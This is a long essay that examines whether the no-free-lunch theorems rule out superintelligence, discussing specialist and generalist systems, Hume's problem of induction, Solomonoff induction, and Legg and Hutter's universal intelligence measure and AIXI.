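Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious even for brains. They argue that only the problems people can handle in practice count, and that these are a tiny share of all possible problems. They write that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

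The differences between people, animals and machines show up only when they face a stated list of tasks with limited time and memory. Given unlimited extra memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could run any learning program that a modern machine can run, so even a basic computer is general in principle. The share of all possible functions that a system can handle does not set people apart either, because it is vanishingly small for a person, an octopus, a thermostat and any machine that anyone will ever build.

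### "More intelligent" at what?

Chollet's other argument needs no theorem:

1. Every assessment of intelligence measures performance on particular problems.
2. Two systems can rank one way on one problem and the other way on another.
3. So "more intelligent" has no meaning until someone names the problem.

The example of translation, accounting and driving supports both premises. The conclusion is also correct, as long as "the problem" can be a large and varied collection of tasks. Chollet wrote that a problem-solving algorithm can be understood only with respect to "a specific problem". That phrase makes it easy to confuse the sound idea that intelligence is relative to some set of tasks with the much stronger idea that every intelligence is limited to one narrow task.

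Some ranges of tasks are wider than others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the standard example of a narrow system, the chess computer Deep Blue, which outperforms humans at chess but cannot apply its abilities to unrelated problems. A person can learn chess, tax law and Portuguese. We can say that the person has broader intelligence if we have a list of tasks that includes more than chess, without taking any view about all possible problems.

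The writer Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody, he says in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, can rank animals as different as a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale by intelligence. He may well be right, and anyone who pictures intelligence as a single line from mouse to Einstein to machine should take the point seriously. But some comparisons are possible even without a complete ranking. A squirrel may be better than most people at remembering where it buried its nuts, but people would still come out ahead overall on any list of tasks that didn't give enormous weight to that skill. Similarly, to call a machine superintelligent is to claim that it would come out ahead of people on any list that didn't give enormous weight to whatever people still do better.

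The octopus thought experiment shows less than Chollet wanted. A newborn brain probably does expect hands, eyes and a mouth, and it might fail in a body that doesn't match. But it could still be capable of a very broad range of tasks in a human body, and Yudkowsky objects that adults could presumably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

Chollet's later statements are more moderate. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *What is Intelligence?*, he still holds that all intelligence is specialised, but adds that every intelligent system has "some degree of generality". If generality comes in degrees, one system can have more of it than another. In a more recent post, he compares the growth of intelligence to making a ball rounder. He writes that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so beyond some point any improvement is marginal. Towell's *Intelligence is a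 Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes this post.

This claim is about how far intelligence can exceed the human level, and it presupposes that the comparison makes sense. A bound alone doesn't establish how far that is. A commenter on Hoel's essay pointed out that the speed of light limits every vehicle, yet machines can still be very fast by human standards.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized." They argue that people's power over the world comes largely from tools and technology, so a single scale of intelligence conflates a system's capability with its power. They do not rely on the no-free-lunch theorems.

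### Specialists against generalists

Hoel's principle and much of the case made by Goldfeder and colleagues come down to a claim about resources:

1. Every real system has limited computing power, memory and data.
2. Whatever it spends on one task is lost to the others.
3. So a specialist beats a generalist with the same resources at the specialist's own task.
4. So no system can be superior at nearly everything.

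Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an approach that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, and they present this as another way of stating the no-free-lunch theorem. But the theorem sets no limit on energy or computing power, because Wolpert and Macready count only queries. Their result does require that gains on some problems be offset by losses on others, and Hoel concludes that getting better in one environment probably always means getting worse in others. It doesn't follow that any two tasks somebody actually faces must trade off against each other.

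To see why, suppose that only 000 and 111 ever occur in the three-box example. A learner that always predicts an empty third box is right about 000 and wrong about 111. If it switches to predicting that the third box will match the first two whenever those agree, it is right about both. As the theorem requires, this gain is offset by a loss, because the learner now gets 110 wrong, which it used to get right. But 110 never occurs, so the loss has no effect on how often the learner is right.

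Whether real tasks compete for resources is therefore an empirical matter, and it depends on how much they have in common. In an invented example, a system's score on a task is r/(r + 10), where r is the computing power that serves the task. A specialist with 90 units scores 0.90, while a generalist that divides 90 units equally between two unrelated tasks scores 0.82 on each. If 60 of the generalist's units instead support something both tasks use, such as the ability to read, and each task gets 15 more, then 75 units serve each task and the generalist scores 0.88 on both. With 180 units, it could match the specialist even if the tasks shared nothing.

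Machine-learning researchers have found that training one network on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. It can also cause "negative transfer", in which performance falls because the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its parameters in opposite directions. Richards cited Gato, a DeepMind model that used a single network for games, conversation and robot control. He read its results as showing that training within a domain still gave better transfer than training across all tasks. This is to be expected when the amount of data is fixed, since relevant examples help more than irrelevant ones, but it doesn't settle how a generalist trained on far more data would compare.

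The critics' best example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers tailored both the architecture and the training to that problem, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. LeCun likewise told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentioned a hope for more generic ones. AlphaFold shows that specialisation can greatly improve performance. Showing that a generalist must do worse would require at least a test in which a general system had comparable data and computing power and still fell short. Goldfeder and colleagues cite no such test, and they call the specialist's advantage "plausible" and "expected".

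In mathematics, however, general-purpose models have outscored specialised systems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI and a version of Google DeepMind's general model Gemini each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

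This was not a controlled experiment, because the problems were different, the general models had another year of research behind them, and Google DeepMind had given Gemini worked solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. But someone who believed that specialists always win would not have expected the result.

Hoel has had to revise his view in the same direction. In 2017 he cited research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole selection of fairly similar computer games. In a later note on The Intrinsic Perspective, he acknowledges that individual agents can now do very well at multiple tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

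Goldfeder and colleagues allow for such cases. They write that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match the protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network. Many large models do something like this. But this exception makes the claim very hard to refute, because any generalist that equals a specialist can be said to contain one. The internal arrangement also doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether one system could outperform people at nearly everything.

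Hoel's other argument comes from biology. He imagines a "superorganism" that resists heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survives more than a tardigrade, multiplies faster than bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas. No such creature could exist, and he thinks the same holds for a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells funny stories and factors immense numbers. But a superintelligence only has to beat people, who play far from perfect Go, so requiring perfection makes his conclusion easier to believe than it should be. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* objects that the trade-offs Kelly and Hoel describe constrain evolved brains but need not constrain artificial ones. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, while a data centre has neither of these limits, though it has others.

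Even if specialists did always beat generalists with the same resources, line 4 would not follow, because line 3 compares generalist machines with specialist machines, while superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans. Suppose a general system predicts protein structures less accurately than AlphaFold but better than any biologist, and at every other cognitive task it also does worse than some specialist machine but better than any human. That system would still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

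### A generalist that calls in specialists

A generalist can also use or build a specialised tool instead of doing the specialised work itself. Byrnes argues that if an AI as general as a competent human did not know how to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold did not exist, it would read papers and try to invent it. He thinks the young mathematician John von Neumann might have managed to build a protein-folding system, a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials if he had thirty years, the relevant literature, a computing cluster and money to hire people. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but working out what kind of system would solve each problem and then building it may require similar skills.

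Richards himself had said that society is good at both art and science because it can call on different people for each, and that a machine could use the same strategy, though he wondered how far one would call the result an AGI. Byrnes would call it one without hesitation. Goldfeder and colleagues also want engineers to combine specialists into larger systems, so much of the remaining dispute is about where one system ends and another begins. The demanding standard for superintelligence set by Legg and Hutter's group counts a team of human experts as a single opponent, so it seems fair to let the machine have a team as well.

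Delegation overcomes the argument from limited resources to the extent that specialists are available or can be built at a reasonable cost. The generalist has to recognise what kind of task it faces, choose a suitable tool and notice when the tool fails. Where data are too scarce to train a specialist, delegation doesn't help it, but its rivals have no trained specialist either. The generalist is at a disadvantage when someone else owns a specialist it can't copy or hire, or when a task leaves no time to find one.

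The no-free-lunch theorems still apply to a generalist combined with specialists. A rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, as Wolpert's example of cross-validation showed, so a generalist that can use a thousand specialists has the same average performance over all possible problems as one that picks among them at random.

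## Does it answer the argument to consider only the world we live in?

The no-free-lunch theorems average evenly over every conceivable problem. The usual reply to the argument from them is to weight problems differently, because a machine on Earth will meet only the problems that the actual world produces. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that human brains evolved on Earth but also work on the Moon, because the two places have so much in common, such as the charge of an electron. People and machines would both fail in a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past, but the machines we build will have to work only in this one.

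Byrnes makes the same point with dice in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. In his view, the theorem amounts to little more than the fact that you can't predict the next roll of a die from earlier ones. Inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is a very different kind of task. He notes that the theorem does not rule out an AI that prints brilliant papers in every field of science every few minutes.

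This reply works only if the world's problems share enough structure for one system to exploit, and if that structure lasts. Researchers can test whether the problems share such structure, but the assumption that it will last is much harder to defend.

### Four ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky uses a possibly biased coin to show how one predictor can be more general than another without being good at everything. Before each flip, a predictor has to state the probability of heads.

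The simplest of his predictors always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but it is badly wrong for one that lands heads 7% of the time, and it never improves.

Laplace's rule of succession starts from the assumption that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails. With the 73% coin, its estimate usually comes close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and from then on it predicts almost as well as the predictor that had that figure built in. It can do the same for any other fixed bias.

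But Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, ignoring their order. If they alternate perfectly for 1,000 flips, it still gives heads a probability of 501/1002, or one half, on the next flip. If the flips keep repeating HTT, its probability for heads settles near one third. A person would see either pattern long before 1,000 flips.

Solomonoff induction extends this to every pattern that a program can produce. It weights each program by the chance that random bits fed to the reference machine would begin with that program. For a program of k bits, that chance is 1/2ᵏ, so each additional bit halves the weight. To predict the next flip, it discards every program whose output disagrees with the flips so far, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print heads next and of those that print tails. Suppose the program "alternate forever" takes 30 bits and "alternate for sixteen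 flips, then print only heads" takes 45. Both fit the first sixteen flips, but the shorter one has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight.

This method can't make many mistakes on a sequence that a short program can generate. Suppose it always predicts the outcome with more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, it discards at least half the remaining weight. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the method never discards that program's weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰, so it can make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything.

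| | Coin with 73% heads | Any other fixed bias | Alternation | Any pattern with a short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Laplace's rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A person | Roughly | Roughly | Yes | Some |
| Solomonoff induction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We can see that the lower rows are more general than the upper ones without considering all possible sequences. If the predictors had to name each flip and every sequence counted equally, all four would tie, as the theorem implies. Even Solomonoff induction fails on some sequences, such as the one in which each flip is the outcome to which it assigns the lower probability. No program can generate that sequence, because if one could, Solomonoff induction would eventually learn to predict it. But a program can generate a sequence that defeats a predictor running on a real computer, by computing the predictor's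 next guess and outputting the opposite.

A more general predictor does worse on some sequences, but the loss can be small. A predictor that always says 50% gives each sequence of 1,000 flips the same probability, 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Laplace's rule gives 1,000 heads in a row a probability of 1/1001, which is about 10²⁹⁸ times as much. Because its probabilities must add up to 1, it gives some other sequences less. A particular sequence with 500 heads and 500 tails gets about a twenty-fifth of what the 50% predictor gives it. Unless you are already certain that the coin is fair, that loss is worth risking for the much larger possible gain.

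### Why an even average is mostly noise

Almost all the weight in an even average falls on sequences without any pattern. To shorten a string of n bits by at least k bits, you need a program of at most n − k bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ such programs, fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ in total, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings, fewer than one in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits. For a one-megabyte file, or eight million bits, 1% is 80,000 bits, and fewer than one such file in 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ can be shortened by that much.

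In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turn this count into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. A program that predicts labels better than chance, together with a list of corrections, forms a short description of those labels. Random labels almost never have a short description, so such a program almost never exists for them. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that fits into 10,000 bits can save only about 0.01 bits per label, so it gets at most about 56% of them right. This holds even if someone chose the classifier after seeing all the labels.

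Under the even average, then, learners tie because hardly any of the problems contain anything to learn.

### Structure in data and in neural networks

Real data are much more compressible than uniformly random data. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program on a collection of Amazon reviews and on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. Including the code needed to unpack them, the reviews shrank to 393.2 megabytes and the recordings to 8.36 gigabytes. If all data sets of the same original size were equally likely, the chance of finding one as compressible as the reviews would be less than one in 10¹²⁹²⁹¹³⁹⁸⁷.

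Files can also be compressible merely because their format wastes space. To check for this, Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the data, which destroys their order but keeps the wasted space. The shuffled reviews compressed only to 836.7 megabytes and the shuffled speech to 9.69 gigabytes. The order of the reviews therefore reduced their compressed size by more than half, and the order of the speech reduced its compressed size by about 14%.

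Structure helps a general learner only if different problems share some of it. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which are designed for images and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. They took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and online advertising, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small network to predict the labels. The network predicted well even though the pixels' positions meant nothing. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy. This is good evidence of shared structure, although it doesn't show that an image network is the best choice for such tables.

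They also questioned whether each problem needs a person to pick the right specialist. If a program picks the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the winner's error rate on fresh data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. In another experiment, they combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination matched the small network's accuracy on the data set CIFAR-10, at about 93.9%, and the large network's on the much bigger ImageNet, at about 81.1%. It did worse than the small network alone on CIFAR-100, with 72.0% accuracy compared with 75.2%.

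Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks prefer simple patterns even before training. They had versions of the language model GPT-2 generate sequences of 100 bits, and measured complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence by repetition. The average was 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, 98.00 for the largest GPT-2 before training and 46.34 after training. The preference before training is therefore statistically clear but tiny, and the much larger one after training could have come from the training text.

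Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, provide stronger evidence because they varied the preference for simple functions itself. Each problem had seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 possible cases. A network had to learn the answers to 64 of them and predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining cases. Mingard and colleagues made a network's preference for simple functions stronger or weaker by changing the spread of its random starting values. Networks with stronger and weaker preferences all learned the training cases perfectly, but those with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on new cases when the true function was simple.

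Even the network with the weaker preference was about 10²⁵ times as likely to start out with one of the simplest functions as with an average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so the complex functions together were still more likely than the simple ones. The other network's preference was strong enough to cancel this growth. Both networks did badly when the true function was very complex. Mingard and colleagues note that their learners would perform equally well on average over all possible functions.

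Later work suggests how such a preference arises. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Random settings therefore tend to give simpler functions. No one yet knows whether this extends to everything a short program can do. One reason for doubt, which Goldblum and colleagues mention, is that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple recursive problems.

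All this supports the reply so far. Real problems share structure, and one kind of learner can exploit it across quite different subjects. But the evidence is biased, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

### Can experience justify the assumption?

The strongest objection is that all this evidence comes from the past. Goldblum and colleagues concede that no mathematical proof can establish what real-world data sets are like in general. If they expect structure because they have found it before, they are already relying on the kind of inference they want to defend. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection against them, citing the result that the no-free-lunch theorem applies again when each past problem is treated as a single data point.

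Suppose a learner has faced the three-box problem on a hundred days, and all three boxes held prizes every time. There are 8¹⁰¹ possible sequences of 101 days, and exactly eight of them fit the record, one for each function possible on day 101. If every sequence has equal weight, three prizes are no more likely on day 101 than three empty boxes, so the learner can infer nothing about that day from the previous hundred. The same count applies on a larger scale if we treat whole histories as data points, and then histories of histories.

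Appealing to evolution does not answer the argument either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The creatures receive a new input each day, and only those that return it unchanged survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, as in their earlier example. If every function is equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives the first day. On the fourth day the input is 0, and again only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer. The others include creatures that compute x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and take the remainder after division by 19, which gave the right answer on the first three days but now gives 9.

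A very small initial bias changes this. Suppose that one creature in a million always returns its input and the rest have random functions. After five days, about 71% of the survivors belong to that minority, and about 73% of all survivors live through the sixth day. Selection can amplify a bias enormously, but it needs an initial bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that nature had such a bias, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

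David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century. He argued that reasoning from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that nothing can justify this assumption. Logic can't justify it, because a world that changes tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience can't either, because arguing from past uniformity to future uniformity already assumes that nature is uniform. Someone who always bets against patterns could use the same circular reasoning to argue that their method should work next time because it has failed so far.

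Nelson Goodman added in the 1950s that "the future will resemble the past" doesn't specify in which respects. The creatures that answer 0 and those that answer 9 both continue a pattern that has held for three days. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) places the no-free-lunch theorems in this tradition.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls the no-free-lunch theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism" in a 2017 article, *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction*. Hume argued that we have no proof that learning from experience works. Under the theorem, learning from experience is also no better than guessing if every possible world is given equal weight.

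### Is an even weighting neutral?

The sceptic's calculation uses even weights, which also need a justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that giving every possibility the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Each unseen label is then a fair coin flip, whatever the learner has already observed. Schurz has pointed out that for infinite sequences of coin flips, even weights imply with probability 1 that heads come up half the time in the long run and that no program could generate the sequence. Even weights are therefore hardly neutral, since anyone who adopts them is certain from the start that there is no pattern to find.

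Wolpert anticipated part of this. He granted that other weightings would favour some algorithms, but pointed to his result that all algorithms tie again on an even average over weightings. So he thought that anyone who relies on a particular algorithm has to justify the weighting that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that an even average over weightings needs justifying as much as an even average over functions does, and that Wolpert hasn't justified it. I don't see how mathematics alone could settle this disagreement.

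A weaker theorem holds without any weighting. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but deny that it leaves all methods equally unjustified. They argue that most standard algorithms take a second input besides the data, called a model, which is a set of candidate answers that the user considers worth trying. The fair test of such an algorithm is how well it does with the model it is given.

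By that test, cross-validation beats the opposite procedure, which Wolpert's imaginary colleague uses. In a simple version that trains on half the data and tests on the other half, the expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), where m is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this bound is under three percentage points. The colleague's procedure comes within the same margin of the worst candidate. This is compatible with Wolpert's result that the two procedures tie, because when labels are random the best and worst candidates are about equally bad.

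The guarantee assumes that all the examples come independently from the same source, and it is of little use if every candidate is poor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that scientists normally defend such assumptions case by case, without appealing to a general principle that nature is uniform. They admit that each defence relies on earlier inferences, which also need defending, so Hume's problem remains. They also note that deep learning fits their account less neatly, because it is hard to separate the method from the model.

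Schurz tries to answer Hume directly. His proposal, meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. It tracks how well every available method has done and combines their predictions, giving more weight to methods with better records. In the long run, suitable versions do at least as well as the best available method on every possible sequence. If a fortune-teller started to outperform the scientists, meta-induction would soon follow the fortune-teller. So far the scientists have the better record, so Schurz concludes that we are justified in continuing to rely on them.

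The even average hides this advantage because it gives essentially no weight to sequences on which one method stays ahead of another in the long run. Wolpert has objected that Schurz's account favours a weighting in which all frequencies are equally likely, the same assumption that underlies Laplace's rule. Schurz (2023) rejects this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, saying that meta-induction is not tied to any particular weighting.

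His guarantee holds, but it compares meta-induction only with the available methods, and the best of these may be no better than guessing. It also concerns the long run, so it doesn't ensure that a method with an excellent record will be right tomorrow. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a method that favours programs that are short given the information a learner already has (its "information vantage point"). They likewise promise only that no realistic alternative will do much better.

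### Human science makes the same assumption

None of these replies proves that the world will stay orderly, but human science relies on that assumption as much as a superintelligence would. For example, an engineer who expects steel to be as strong next year as it is now can't answer Hume's problem of induction any better than a machine can.

Calling a machine superintelligent also means comparing it with people. If all the regularities that science has found broke down tomorrow, both the machine and the people it was supposed to surpass would lose their abilities. A partial change might hurt one more than the other, depending on their inductive biases, but the theorems don't show which. To be consistent, someone who rejects superintelligence because induction lacks a proof should also stop expecting medicines to keep working.

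A more ordinary doubt does apply especially to new machines. A system may do well on the problems its developers tested and then fail on others because it relied on a pattern that only the test problems shared. People make such mistakes too, so a laboratory that hires a chemist on the strength of past work takes the same kind of risk as one that buys a machine on the strength of its test results. But we have long experience of where human judgement tends to go wrong, and much less with any new machine. More varied tests can reduce this doubt.

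## How does the simplicity-weighted measure of intelligence work?

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence includes every environment that a computer could simulate, not just the problems of the actual world, and gives simpler environments more weight. An agent's score is a weighted sum, like the scores of systems A and B, but it covers infinitely many tasks, and the weights come from a formula instead of from somebody's interests.

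### From a definition to a formula

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) begins with definitions of intelligence by psychologists, such as W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems". These definitions all involve an agent, an environment it doesn't fully know, and a goal. Legg and Hutter drew on them to define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

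The agent and the environment are easy to express in mathematics. The agent is a policy, which may give each possible action a probability instead of always choosing the same one. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. Goals are harder to express, because a goal built into the agent would limit it to that goal, and nobody can explain a new goal in words to a dog or a simple program. Legg and Hutter therefore express every goal through rewards. Dog trainers do the same when they decide which trick earns a treat that the dog always wants.

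If an environment can give a reward of 1 in every round forever, an agent that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds both end up with an infinite total, so their totals can't be used to rank them. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards. At a rate of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away, so the agent in effect plans about 20 rounds ahead. But any such horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An environment might offer at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Someone still has to decide how much early rewards count relative to late ones, but this weighting is now set separately within each environment.

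They also require the environments to be computable, since nobody could use a computer to test an agent in any other kind. If K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves the weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and Σ_μ sums over all computable environments with capped rewards. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. The weights add up to at most 1 because, on the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another.

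Their reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that one should adopt the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. An agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has to guess from what has happened so far. With these weights, agents that guess in line with Occam's razor do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap, because even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, a task doesn't matter less because it takes longer to describe. The weights have to shrink for the sum to be finite, but they don't have to halve with each extra bit of description.

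### Which simple agents score higher?

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against a few agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It collects some reward by luck, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight.

A basic learner beats both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. A great many environments have some regularity that it can use, though it would play chess very badly.

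This learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down", but the table doesn't record the agent's previous action. A second learner, whose table covers the last two rounds, can discover this pattern and every pattern the first learner can.

Both learners look only at the next reward. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, an agent that rests at the bottom gets 1/32 in the first round and 1/64 in the second. One that climbs gets nothing in the first round and 1/4 in the second, when it slides down. Climbing earns more over the two rounds (0.25 against about 0.05), but both learners stay at the bottom except when they climb by chance. A third learner chooses its actions by the sum of the next two rewards it expects, so it learns to climb. It scores higher than the second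 learner, which scores higher than the first.

This ranking is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally and don't calculate any scores. Their argument also leaves out that a longer memory needs a bigger table, which takes longer to fill, so the second learner will be slower than the first wherever the additional information is useless. They say it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher, and they don't know how people would score. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as well.

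### The simplest environments dominate

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 5, 10 and 20 bits. Agent C gets a perfect score in the first and zero in the others, while agent D does the reverse.

| Environment | Weight | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.03125 | 0.00098 |

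C scores 1/32 and D about 1/1,000, so C has 32 times D's universal intelligence. C also gets 97% of the highest possible score even though it fails completely at two of the three tasks. If the 5-bit task is to keep pressing the same button and the other two involve some learning, most people would call D more intelligent.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the full measure has the same bias. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that performance in those of 100 bits or less almost completely determines an agent's score. Any single environment above 100 bits has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, so an agent that mastered one complicated profession would make practically no difference to its score.

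However, many complicated environments together can have as much weight as one simple environment. If there were 32,768 environments of 20 bits, their combined weight would be 1/32, the same as that of the single 5-bit environment, and an agent that could learn all of them would equal agent C. Alexander's objection is still right in principle, because all the weights add up to at most 1, so the environments beyond some length must have almost no combined weight. But that length depends on the reference machine, and he offers no calculation to show that it is 100 bits, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

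Alexander proposes a way to compare two agents without adding up rewards. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more in it, however small the margin, and a mathematical device called a free ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. This goes to the opposite extreme, because if each environment has one vote, simple environments lose all their influence. No finite set of environments can affect the result, and only finitely many have a complexity at or below any given limit, such as 100 bits. Nobody can carry out the comparison either, because logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that it is impossible to exhibit one.

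### AIXI

Universal intelligence can also be understood as the reward an agent should expect in an environment drawn at random, with a probability equal to the environment's weight, when the agent doesn't know which one was drawn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this expected reward. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score by definition, provided that it and the measure use the same reference machine, so its top score is not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence. If the reference machines differ, AIXI can score badly.

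To see how AIXI chooses, suppose that the 5-bit environment rewards only "left", the 10-bit one only "right" and the 20-bit one only "wait". Each gives a reward of 1/2 for the correct action in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Before the first move, AIXI assigns the three environments probabilities of about 97%, 3% and 0.003%, so it goes left. If it gets no reward, it can rule out the first environment. The second is still 1,024 times as likely as the third, so AIXI goes right, and if that also fails, it waits from then on. Its total reward is 1 in the first environment, 1/2 in the second and 1/4 in the third.

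The full version has to do this for every computable environment and consider every possible future after each action. No computer can run it. Even if a computer could find the complexity of every environment, the remaining calculation would be far too long.

Agents with the right knowledge can easily beat AIXI at particular tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. The book compares AIXI with Google's self-driving system, which has that knowledge but would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Hutter had proved that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property when all computable environments are included,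 because wherever two policies choose differently, some environment rewards the first choice and punishes the second.

AIXI doesn't always learn to act optimally, even with unlimited time. It tries an unfamiliar action only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss, so it may never discover that an action it has avoided would have been better. Researchers had conjectured that it would almost surely end up acting optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general. More exploration helps, as in Thompson sampling, where the agent picks an environment at random according to the probabilities it currently assigns and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

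### How large is the free lunch?

Bruce Edmonds argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that their measure uses uneven weights. But Igel and Toussaint showed that even with uneven weights, all search algorithms perform equally well on average if functions that are rearrangements of one another have equal weight. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter prove that simplicity weighting breaks this condition once there are enough points to search. Suppose a function is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program can describe the function however many points there are. If it is at a typical position among a million, the description needs about 20 more bits, which makes the weight about a million times smaller. A search for the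 1 therefore does better on average if it checks the first point early.

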